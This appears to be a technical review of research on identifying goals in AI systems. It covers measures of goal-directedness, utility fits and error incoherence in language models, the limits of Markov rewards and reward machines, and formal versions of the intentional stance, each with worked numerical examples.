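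MEG also covers only the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their opening move can score very differently if that move takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement after deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, or examining the system's internal workings. A later theorem, that behaviour alone cannot identify agents, supports examining the internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that calculating MEG may be impractical in large environments, and their own experiments ran on a laptop.

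### Choices and errors of trained language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test for large language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each a description of a state of the world, and checked whether each model's choices fitted a single utility function.

Since models do not always give the same answer, the fitted function allows for randomness. In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

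Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models expressed clearer preferences, and their choices fitted a utility function better. Their choices among three outcomes were less likely to form a cycle. The probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if each of the three choices were made by tossing a coin. Avoiding cycles does restrict behaviour, because the method treats an outcome as the same option whatever it is compared with. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same approach to study models' preferences about education.

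A system can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. If a program always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle and a utility function fits them perfectly, but the program would do nothing to bring about an outcome beginning with A. The forced choices are therefore evidence that larger models rank described outcomes more stably, but evidence that they pursue those outcomes has to come from what they do when they can act.

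In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They divided models' errors on tasks that require reasoning or a series of actions into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

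For example, suppose the correct answer is 10 and error is measured by the squared distance from it. A model that always answers 13 has an error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time is right on average. Its error is also 9, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 half the time has a bias contribution of 4 and a variance contribution of 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

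Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and they concluded that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate the incoherence on its own.

These results count against the view that a model's failures on long tasks all come from steadily pursuing one wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about whether the model has an objective at all. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders at random has a fixed objective and incoherent errors. The errors of a clock that runs ten minutes fast are perfectly coherent, though the clock has no objective. Error-incoherence can also rise when a model improves. If training reduces the bias from 9 to 1 and leaves the variance at 1, the incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the total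 error falls from 10 to 2.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because small inconsistencies in single choices can add up over a long task. A model that makes its usual choice 99 times in 100 will make 100 independent choices without deviating only 37 per cent of the time. The evidence for a single stable objective would be stronger if a utility function fitted to a model's answers also predicted its actions in long tasks, including tasks where researchers had changed what those actions do.

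## What memoryless rewards can and cannot express, 2021 to 2026

A designer, unlike an observer, starts with a goal and needs a reward that expresses it. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that such a reward always exists. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

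Sutton's hypothesis leaves open what the reward may depend on. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov, or memoryless, reward. Whether the hypothesis holds for such rewards depends on what counts as a goal.

### One policy is easy, several are not

A reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other is enough to make a policy the only optimal one, provided the policy prescribes one action in each of finitely many states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the problem of finding a reward for a single such policy "rather trivial". As with Dewey's O-maximisers, the exception is a policy of acting at random, which no memoryless reward can make the only optimal policy.

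Difficulties begin when the designer would accept more than one policy. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two window boxes and puts a red or white flower in the box at each visit. Its owner wants the boxes to have different colours and doesn't mind which is which. In the left box, red earns a and white earns b. In the right box, red earns c and white earns d. If the robot starts on the left, the four memoryless policies have these returns.

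| Left box | Right box | Return, multiplied by 1 − γ² | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | a + γd | Yes |
| White | Red | b + γc | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + γc | No |
| White | White | b + γd | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of a, b, c and d can make both unacceptable policies return less than the acceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, so are both unacceptable ones.

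Abel and colleagues use this pattern as their main example of a task that no Markov reward can express. They prove that this remains true even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or change how actions move the agent between the two states.

Skalse and Abate give the general rule for policies that must be optimal from every state. The acceptable policies must be exactly those that always choose from a list of permitted actions for each state. Any mixture of two acceptable policies must then be acceptable too. This excludes the task "always go in the same direction" on a grid. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is going north in some squares and east in others.

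Few sets of policies are the optimal set for some Markov reward. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, which form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 of those sets qualify, because each state has seven possible lists of optimal actions.

### Three kinds of task and a way to check them

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learner, Bob, who has only the rewards she gives him. They consider three kinds of task Alice might have in mind.

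| Task | What Alice specifies | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Give them all the same return, and every other policy less |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or equal to which others | Rank their returns in the same way |
| Ordering of trajectories | The same for sequences of N states and actions | Rank the discounted rewards of the sequences in the same way |

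The orderings may leave some pairs unranked. They also let Alice express preferences that a single best policy does not capture. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the best route but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three kinds of task, some pairs of environment and task have no suitable Markov reward. The window boxes provide an example of all three. Abel and Ho later summarised the theorem too strongly, as saying that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward expresses. In a world with one state, Alice can express any set by giving 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

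Alice could relax her demand by letting the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Suppose the owner objects only to white flowers in both boxes. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for white, in either box, gives the three acceptable policies higher returns than the fourth. No reward can give those three equal returns and the fourth a lower one. Relaxing the demand does not help the owner who wants different colours, because the sums in the table still match.

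Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a reward for a task or shows that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and calculate their frequencies too.
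3. Search for rewards, within some fixed range, that give all the acceptable policies the same return and beat every fringe policy by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.

The conditions in the last step are linear in the rewards, so standard linear programming can solve them efficiently. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no Markov reward does. In the window-box example, both unacceptable policies are on the fringe. Adding their two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the largest ε is zero.

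The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies beyond the fringe because a learner can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. If every optimal policy were unacceptable, a path of such changes from an acceptable policy would have to enter the fringe, where the return is lower. Such changes never lower the return, so some acceptable policy must be optimal. A path to it from any unacceptable policy must also cross the fringe, so the unacceptable policy's return is no higher than that of some fringe policy. With ten states and four actions, each acceptable policy has only 30 neighbours, out of more than a million policies.

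The method is efficient relative to the length of Alice's list, which may be very long. It works only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward for an ordering of policies is NP-hard if Alice may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, so a fast general method for that case is unlikely to exist.

They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike, because policies that differ in more states have more mixtures, and Alice would have to accept them all. Two policies that differ in one state have no mixtures, whereas two that differ in all four have 14.

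A second experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, both chose a direction that could not lead into it and relied on a slip to make progress. With the reward that the algorithm designed, a standard learning method quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the same method tended to settle on policies slightly different from those two.

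### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues derive the ranking of policies from the designer's preferences over prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. A ≿ B means that prospect A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In t·A, the agent first goes through a single step t, consisting of an observation and an action, and then through A.

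| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The designer can compare any two prospects |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Her preferences do not go round in a circle |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing the same chance of C into both prospects does not change their order |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |
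| Temporal γ-indifference | [t·A + γ(t)B]/(1 + γ(t)) ~ [t·B + γ(t)A]/(1 + γ(t)) | Putting step t first multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(t) |

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms. A preference satisfies them exactly when it ranks options by the expected value of some utility function u. They already exclude some goals that sound reasonable. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximise its takings while averaging no more than one complaint a day. Careful driving brings in £100 and one complaint a day, and fast driving £200 and two complaints, so the firm prefers careful driving. Now suppose that a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi stays in the garage, earning nothing and drawing no complaints. Fast driving then averages £100 and one complaint, which meets the limit, while careful driving averages only £50. The firm now prefers fast driving,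 which violates independence. Continuity fails for someone who prefers £2 to £1 but would refuse any risk of death, however small, to get the extra pound.

The fifth condition is new. If γ(t) is 1, it requires the designer to value a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and "B" as much as one between "t, then B" and "A". Both gambles give even chances of A and B and an even chance of going through t, so they differ only in whether A or B comes after t. A smaller γ(t) allows for discounting.

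To see why this condition produces a Markov reward, write it in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the usual formula for a discounted return. Working backwards from this formula recovers the condition. Bowling and colleagues thus prove that a preference has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five conditions, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

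The owner of the window boxes satisfies the first four conditions if she gives a utility of 1 to different colours and 0 to the same colour, but no utilities for the separate steps satisfy the fifth. After planting red on the left, she prefers white on the right. Since γ(t) can't be negative, white on the right must then be better on its own than red on the right. After planting white on the left, she prefers red on the right, so the opposite must also hold, which is a contradiction. The fifth condition allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two futures, but not to reverse their order.

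### Risk and the ability to go back

Skalse and Abate usually require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimal policy. Their reason is that training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to guide the learner among the others.

One goal they examine is caution. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a concave utility function, such as the square root, which gives the sure amount a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66. A designer might try to make an agent cautious by adjusting each step's reward so that the new return is a concave function of the old one.

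A small example shows why this fails. Let the discount factor be 0.5, and let three kinds of step earn rewards of 0, ½ and 1. Receiving ½ forever returns 1, and so does receiving 1 once and then nothing. Any function of the old return must give these two sequences the same value. Suppose the designer keeps the rewards of 0 and 1 but changes the middle one to v. The first sequence now returns 2v and the second still returns 1, so v must still be ½ for the two to be equal.

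Skalse and Abate prove the general result for discount factors of 0.5 or more. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of steps in the same order, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. At these discount factors, sequences that combine two kinds of step can produce any return between those from repeating either one, and the resulting ties determine every other reward. They concede that Markov rewards can express more in particular environments. If every route leads to a different final state, for example, that state identifies the route, so a designer who knows the environment can give each route any total reward.

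Caution also requires memory in the agent. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose it maximises the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. If the state doesn't record the first reward, no memoryless policy can make that choice, and a Markov reward always has a memoryless optimal policy.

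The same problem affects goals that combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a designer's way of combining the rewards, a weighted sum of them does too. No Markov reward can therefore express the goal of maximising the smaller of two total rewards, except in special cases such as when the same total is always smaller.

Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Imagine two houses that differ only in the cellar door, which opens from both sides in one house and locks behind the robot in the other. Entering the cellar is the same action in the same state, so a Markov reward gives it the same number in both houses, but entering breaks the instruction only in the second. A designer who knows the house can list the places from which the robot can get back and penalise entering any other. They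 prove that a reward can express any task of this kind in a single known environment. No one reward works in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible, so the same instruction can need different rewards in different houses.

They argue that such instructions are useful when an engineer trains a robot in an imperfect simulation, because staying away from places where an accident could easily happen leaves more room for error than only avoiding accidents. They also sketch, but do not build, a learner that separately estimates how well it could return to the start from each state and scales its main reward accordingly.

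### Giving the reward a memory

One bit of memory in the reward is enough to express what the owner of the window boxes wants. The bit records the last colour the robot planted, and the reward is 1 whenever the next flower is the other colour. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 at every visit after the first, and both unacceptable ones earn nothing. The robot needs no memory to follow an acceptable policy because it can see which box it is at, whereas the alternating machine needed its bit to choose actions as well as for the reward.

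A single bit of memory can act as a very small reward machine. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent eventually receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The reward machine has to remember which metal the agent collected, but not the route it took. Ordinary reward machines give fixed rewards and can't represent noisy ones, so the paper introduces stochastic reward machines, whose rewards are random.

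*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines the environment state and the reward machine's state into a single state. Earlier methods typically learned a separate set of values for each machine state.

The rewards a machine can express depend on how much it can store. *Reward Machines* compares the original version's expressive power to that of a regular language, which covers sequences, loops and conditions but not unlimited counting. A robot that must put down exactly as many boxes as it has picked up may need a more expressive machine. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds counting and stored values for tasks like this. A designer can go further and let the reward be any function of the whole history, but *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) objects to an earlier design of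 this type because a suitable function would make the machine unnecessary.

Even unlimited memory does not make every set of policies expressible. Suppose a robot sees a light once, red or green with equal probability, and then presses one of two buttons. Its owner, in another room, wants to learn the colour from the button. Either code will do, as long as the robot presses different buttons for the two colours. Whether it does so depends on its responses to both colours, but a history contains only one light and one press. No score for histories can therefore take account of what the robot would have done if the light had been the other colour. The expected score is a term for red plus a term for green, so the scores of the two codes again add up to the same total as those of the two useless policies, which press the same button for both colours. A reward can specify either code alone, but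 it can't make both codes optimal without making the useless policies optimal as well.

### Adding a running total

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a different kind of memory to the state. It is a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock. When the agent receives a reward r, its stock changes from c to

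c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ converts the total into the units of the next step, when rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that starts with a stock of 0 and receives a reward of 1 ends up with a stock of 2, because a reward of 2 at the next step is worth the same as a reward of 1 now.

The designer chooses the initial stock and a function f. The agent maximises the expected value of f applied to the initial stock plus the return. Suppose each apple is worth 1, there is no discounting, f(x) = −|x| and the initial stock is −3. The best possible final total is 0, so the agent collects exactly three apples and then stops. With an initial stock of −1, it would collect one. Both agents have the same f and differ only in their initial stock, though someone who watched them might conclude that they had different goals. The stock is a number inside the agent, much like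 the music capital of Stigler and Becker's listener.

The stock turns this objective into an ordinary reward, f(c′) − f(c), which pays 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each one after that. With discounting, the reward for this f becomes γf(c′) − f(c). Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the method extends to other functions f that satisfy a scaling condition, which ensures that discounting doesn't change the agent's preferences as time passes. They also trained a single agent to reach different scores in the video game Pong, using the stock to specify the target.

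Some forms of caution become expressible too. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst half. By this measure the sure 5 scores 5 and the gamble between 11 and nothing scores 0. For any target return, the reward penalises the agent for falling short, and the agent needs to know only how far it still has to go, which the stock records. The designer then searches for the target that gives the best result. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the reward now depends on something the original state did not contain.

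The running total does not help with every goal. Suppose a designer considers every chance of ending with a loss equally unacceptable, whether it is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If the only possible outcomes are a loss and a gain, an expected utility can rank those two chances equally only by giving both outcomes the same score, which also ranks them equal to no chance of a loss. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on states and stocks can reproduce this goal. Maximising a reward with a simple penalty for losses would still produce a policy that never loses, if one exists, but the reward would wrongly favour some policies that sometimes lose over others. A planning method that tracks the whole distribution of returns can optimise the goal as stated, at least for tasks of limited length without discounting.

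### Reward as notation

All these results fit Abel and Ho's view that a reward is notation for a preference among policies. On this view, a richer notation might express a goal that no Markov reward can.

Abel and Ho use reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, as their example of two notations with the same meaning. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change the ranking of policies. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that scores states. The ranking stays the same because, over an unlimited run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does.

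Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who trains for a marathon and rewards herself for improving on the previous day. Suppose she is either slow or fast, and each improvement earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, becoming fast and staying fast earns 1 in total, while becoming fast, slowing down and improving again forever earns about 5.26, so the reward has changed her goal. If she instead scores being slow as 0 and being fast as 1 and applies the formula, an improvement earns 0.9, a relapse loses 1 and each further day of staying fast loses 0.1. Both plans then add 0 in total, so the choice between them depends only on her original goal.

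Notations with the same meaning may still differ in usefulness. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more. The two are nearly equivalent, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

An agent's preferences depend on both its rewards and its rule for combining them. Given a choice between a reward of 10 now and 12 at the next step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits, but one with a discount factor of 0.8 takes the 10. An engineer who found a table of rewards inside a machine would therefore also need to know how the machine combines them to work out what it prefers.

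## Reading goals and beliefs into a machine's internal state, 2021 to 2026

Few machines store their rewards in a labelled table, so anyone inspecting one has to interpret its internal states. One way is to take Dennett's intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Dennett applied the stance to people, animals, machines and even hypothetical aliens, wherever it gave a useful interpretation of their behaviour. The observer chooses whether to take the stance, and its success does not prove that the system really has beliefs. Dennett kept the idea informal, but from 2021 several researchers tried to state exactly when such a description is consistent with a system's internal workings or with its complete behaviour.

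### When an internal state can count as a belief

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) covers only beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and goals. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, one whose state the agent cannot see.) The second paper assumes an observer who already knows how the machine works and proposes an interpretation of it. The interpretation includes a model of an outside world with a hidden state, a reward that depends on the hidden state and the machine's action, and a belief for each of the machine's internal states. A belief assigns a probability to every possible hidden state.

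The interpretation has to meet two conditions. Suppose the machine is in internal state m, acts, receives input i and moves to internal state m′. The new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule prescribes:

b(h′ | m′) = P(h′, i | m) / P(i | m).

Here b(h′ | m′) is the probability that the interpretation assigns to hidden state h′ when the machine is in m′, and P is the model's prediction given the belief and action assigned to m. The second condition is that the machine's action in each internal state is optimal given the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean a machine together with such an interpretation.

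Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three internal states and two possible inputs. With some outputs added, it might stand in front of two doors and, at each step, receive a flash from a lamp on the left or the right.

| Internal state | Action | Next state after a left flash | Next state after a right flash | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waits | 1 | 2 | Food is equally likely behind either door |
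| 1 | Opens the left door | 1 | Any | Food is behind the left door |
| 2 | Opens the right door | Any | 2 | Food is behind the right door |

In the observer's model, the food is always behind the same door and the lamp always flashes on that side. Opening the door with the food earns 1, opening the other door earns −2 and waiting earns 0. In state 0, opening either door would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so waiting is optimal. A left flash then raises the probability of food on the left from 0.5 to 1, and opening the left door becomes optimal. Both conditions hold. If a right flash follows, it has probability 0 under the model, so Bayes' rule does not define an update and the machine may move to any state, even at random.

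The lamp, the food and the rewards need not exist as they do in the model. If the lamp flashes at random, the machine's beliefs are wrong but still consistent. The machine also never receives the rewards. The observer could instead suppose that the lamp flashes on the side without food and that the machine wants to open the empty door. State 1 would then be the belief that the food is on the right, and the machine would work exactly as before.

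These conditions exclude some noisy machines. If a fault occasionally sends the machine from state 0 to state 2 after a left flash, states 1 and 2 can both follow the same evidence. Under this model they must then hold the same belief, yet they lead to different actions. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other on any input, every state must hold the same belief. In Biehl and Virgo's version, the machine must then always take the same action. This applies even if the faults are one in a million, because the condition depends only on which moves are possible. Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition leaves out approximate reasoners.

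Without noise, the conditions exclude almost nothing. For any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs, an observer can invent a hidden state that always matches the machine's internal state, treat the machine as certain of that hidden state, and assign a reward of 1 to whatever the machine does in it. This construction is the internal counterpart of an indicator utility function. Under it, the clockwork toy that presses A, B, A, B counts as an agent in a world where the correct button alternates, and it is always certain which button is correct.

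Another example from Virgo and colleagues shows how widely two interpretations of the same machine can differ. The machine counts the heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Suppose it also guesses the next toss, choosing heads if heads are ahead and tails otherwise, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess. In one interpretation, the machine starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. In the other, it assumes that the coin lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time and works out which. After 1,010 heads and 1,000 tails, the machine gives the next toss a 50.2 per cent chance of heads in the first interpretation and almost 75 per cent in the second, but it guesses heads in both. An observer could tell the two interpretations apart by seeing how much the machine would stake on its guess, but only if the observer already knew what the machine was trying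 to win.

The free energy principle, a theory that began in neuroscience, narrows the choice of interpretations by deriving a system's model from its actual surroundings. Biehl and Virgo object that this means the model can never be wrong. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these interpretations with an older idea in control theory. Roughly, a controller that perfectly cancels outside disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them.

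### Behaviour without the mechanism

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs fit a system's behaviour, without considering its internal states. They represent behaviour as a transducer, which gives the probabilities of the system's next output and, after each output and input, becomes a new transducer for the rest of the interaction. A transducer is nearly the same as a policy, but it omits responses to actions the system would never take. They assume that the observer knows the whole transducer, including how the system would respond to inputs it has not yet received. The proofs are in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

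The observer then imagines an environment that, at each step, gives the system an observation and may also produce a success signal the system cannot see. The observer supposes that the system's goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. The imagined environment therefore represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the observer usually knows the environment and infers only the reward.

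Every system is optimal for some environment of this kind, because all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success never occurs. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask which behaviours can be uniquely optimal for some environment, and prove that these are exactly the deterministic ones.

A random behaviour cannot qualify, for the same reason that a utility function cannot specify tossing a coin. Its chance of success is an average of the chances of deterministic behaviours, and at least one of those must do at least as well as the average.

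The other half of the proof applies to any deterministic behaviour π. McGregor and colleagues build a test environment that returns a random observation at every step and produces success with probability 3/4 as long as the system follows π. After the first departure from π, success never occurs again. A system that follows π fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually.

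Any behaviour other than π has some chance of failing for ever, so π is the only optimum. For example, suppose there are two possible observations, and a rival departs from π only at the third step and only if the first two observations were both red. The probability of two reds is 1/4, and the probability of no success in the first three steps is 1/64. The rival therefore fails with probability 1/256, while π succeeds with probability 1. The same calculation applies to every other rival.

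McGregor and colleagues prove that, if the system has at least two actions, a test environment can specify a behaviour only if success is never certain and no observation is impossible. If success were certain at some step, the system's later behaviour would make no difference, and if some observation were impossible, its response to that observation would make no difference either. Leike and Hutter build the same threat of losing all future success into a dogmatic prior, but they install the belief in the agent, whereas here an observer attributes it to the system.

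### A challenge for detecting agents

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If being an agent means being optimal for some goal and some beliefs, then everything is an agent, and an observer cannot distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour. Requiring the goal and beliefs to specify the behaviour excludes only systems that act at random, so a clockwork toy still counts as an agent.

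Tests such as Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices test remain possible, but the theorem shows that they can exclude something only with further assumptions, such as a list of plausible goals or a preference for short descriptions. They cannot exclude anything if the observer allows every goal and every belief and treats them all alike.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledged in January 2025 that their framework could not rank the attributions it permits. An observer can always explain a deterministic system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. They suspect that such an explanation will rarely be useful. Dennett thought that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others, and the framework does not yet capture this difference. McGregor and colleagues suggest that the answer may lie in the limits on what real agents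 can compute and remember. Kosoy's score may offer another, because it penalises goals and beliefs that take as long to describe as the behaviour itself.

The framework also does not capture the form in which a system holds a belief. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs describe the same situation. The framework represents both beliefs with the same imagined environment, even though the difference between them might show up in the person's delays and mistakes.

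### Acting as if success has not come yet

McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system without limits on its memory or computation is optimal for an imagined environment now, an observer can always attribute the same goal to it at the next step, with updated beliefs. The update must take account of the latest action and observation, but it is unusual in also assuming that success has not yet occurred, even if it has.

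In their example, an agent succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. In X it needs action A for a second success, and in Y it needs action B for its first. The table assumes the right action always works.

| Second action | Chance of success at the second step | Chance of at least one success overall |
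|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

After ordinary updating, X is nine times as likely as Y. The agent should still plan as if it were in Y and choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal and the second action makes no difference. A shipwrecked sailor who cannot tell whether the first distress call got through should plan as if it did not, for the same reason. An agent that plans only for success from now on would instead favour A, because X is more likely.

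Ordinary updating also works if the observer changes the imagined environment so that success can occur only once. Action A then has no chance of success at the second step and B has a chance of 0.1, so the agent again chooses B. McGregor and colleagues prove that this change never alters a behaviour's overall chance of at least one success. An observer can therefore describe the agent's beliefs in either of two ways, with or without updating on an imaginary failure.

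The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent's remaining behaviour were not optimal for the updated environment. Some other behaviour would then do better over the remaining steps. An agent that followed the original behaviour until that history and then switched to the better one would have a higher chance of success from the start, which contradicts the assumption that the original behaviour was optimal.

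This gives a precise sense in which an objective can stay fixed while beliefs change. But every behaviour is optimal for some goal, so every system can have a goal that persists in this sense, and this does not distinguish a special class of systems. The theorem also guarantees only that the updated goal is one of those an observer may attribute to the system at the next step. The observer could instead attribute a new goal at every step and still be consistent with the system's behaviour.

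### A driver with no memory

The argument can fail for agents with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver with no memory is on a motorway with endless identical exits and wants to leave at the second one, but never knows how many exits have gone by.

Such a driver must continue with the same probability c at every exit. To succeed, the driver has to continue once and then leave, which happens with probability

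c(1 − c).

The chance of success is zero for a driver who always continues or always leaves. It is highest, at one in four, when the driver continues with probability c = ½. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal behaviour for a driver without memory. A driver who could remember one exit would always succeed by passing the first and taking the second.

The earlier proof that random behaviour can't be the only optimum does not apply here, because it would replace the coin-tossing driver with a mixture of drivers who need a memory, such as one who continues at the first exit and leaves at the second. A driver without a memory could mix only fixed probabilities of continuing. For example, a driver who tossed a coin before the journey and then always continued or always left would never succeed. The proof still applies to a limited class of agents if the class contains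 every deterministic behaviour, and an environment can then specify only those behaviours.

The driver's goal also fails to carry over from one exit to the next. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated goal is to leave at the next one, but the driver still tosses a fair coin and succeeds half the time. A driver who leaves with probability 0.99 at every exit could also have passed the first exit, though rarely, and would now succeed 99 per cent of the time. The coin-tossing driver is therefore not optimal for the updated goal, even among drivers with no memory. Switching from ½ to 0.99 after the first exit would solve the problem, but the driver would have to remember passing it.

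This failure also occurs without random behaviour. In another of McGregor and colleagues' examples, a deterministic machine must begin with a special action and then keep repeating the latest of several signals. It has exactly one memory state for each signal, but it needs one of those states for the special action, so it cannot also use that state to repeat a signal. This machine is the best of its kind for the whole task, but after the first step, a machine that used that state almost entirely for repeating the signal would do better.

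An observer can still attribute a lasting goal to the driver by supposing that the driver doesn't care which exit to take, but this no longer explains why the coin is fair. For an agent with limited memory, the goal that best explains its behaviour as a whole may therefore fail to explain its behaviour from a later step onwards.

### Different memories, the same behaviour

Behaviour can leave an agent's internal state undetermined, as well as its goal. In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, Wilson (2025) describes a deterministic agent by two rules, one that chooses an action from its memory and one that updates the memory after each action and observation. Two agents are equivalent if they produce the same results in every deterministic environment. Wilson proves that each class of equivalent agents corresponds to exactly one process function, a mathematical object from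 the foundations of physics.

The alternating machine whose bit flips is equivalent in this sense to the one whose bit records the last button pressed, because their update rules differ only after a press that neither machine ever makes. Wilson's definition is strict because it requires equivalent agents to have the same possible memory states and move to the same next state at every step.

McGregor and colleagues compare machines only by their outputs, which allows much larger internal differences. An engineer can rename a machine's states or add redundant ones without changing its behaviour. For example, the machine that guesses coin tosses could store the number of heads minus the number of tails instead of both totals and still make the same guesses. Its state would then be the same after one head and one tail as before any tosses. But an agent that began by considering every bias equally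 likely would, after those two tosses, think a bias near one-half more likely. The interpretation with an unknown bias therefore fits the machine that stores both totals but not the one that stores only the difference.

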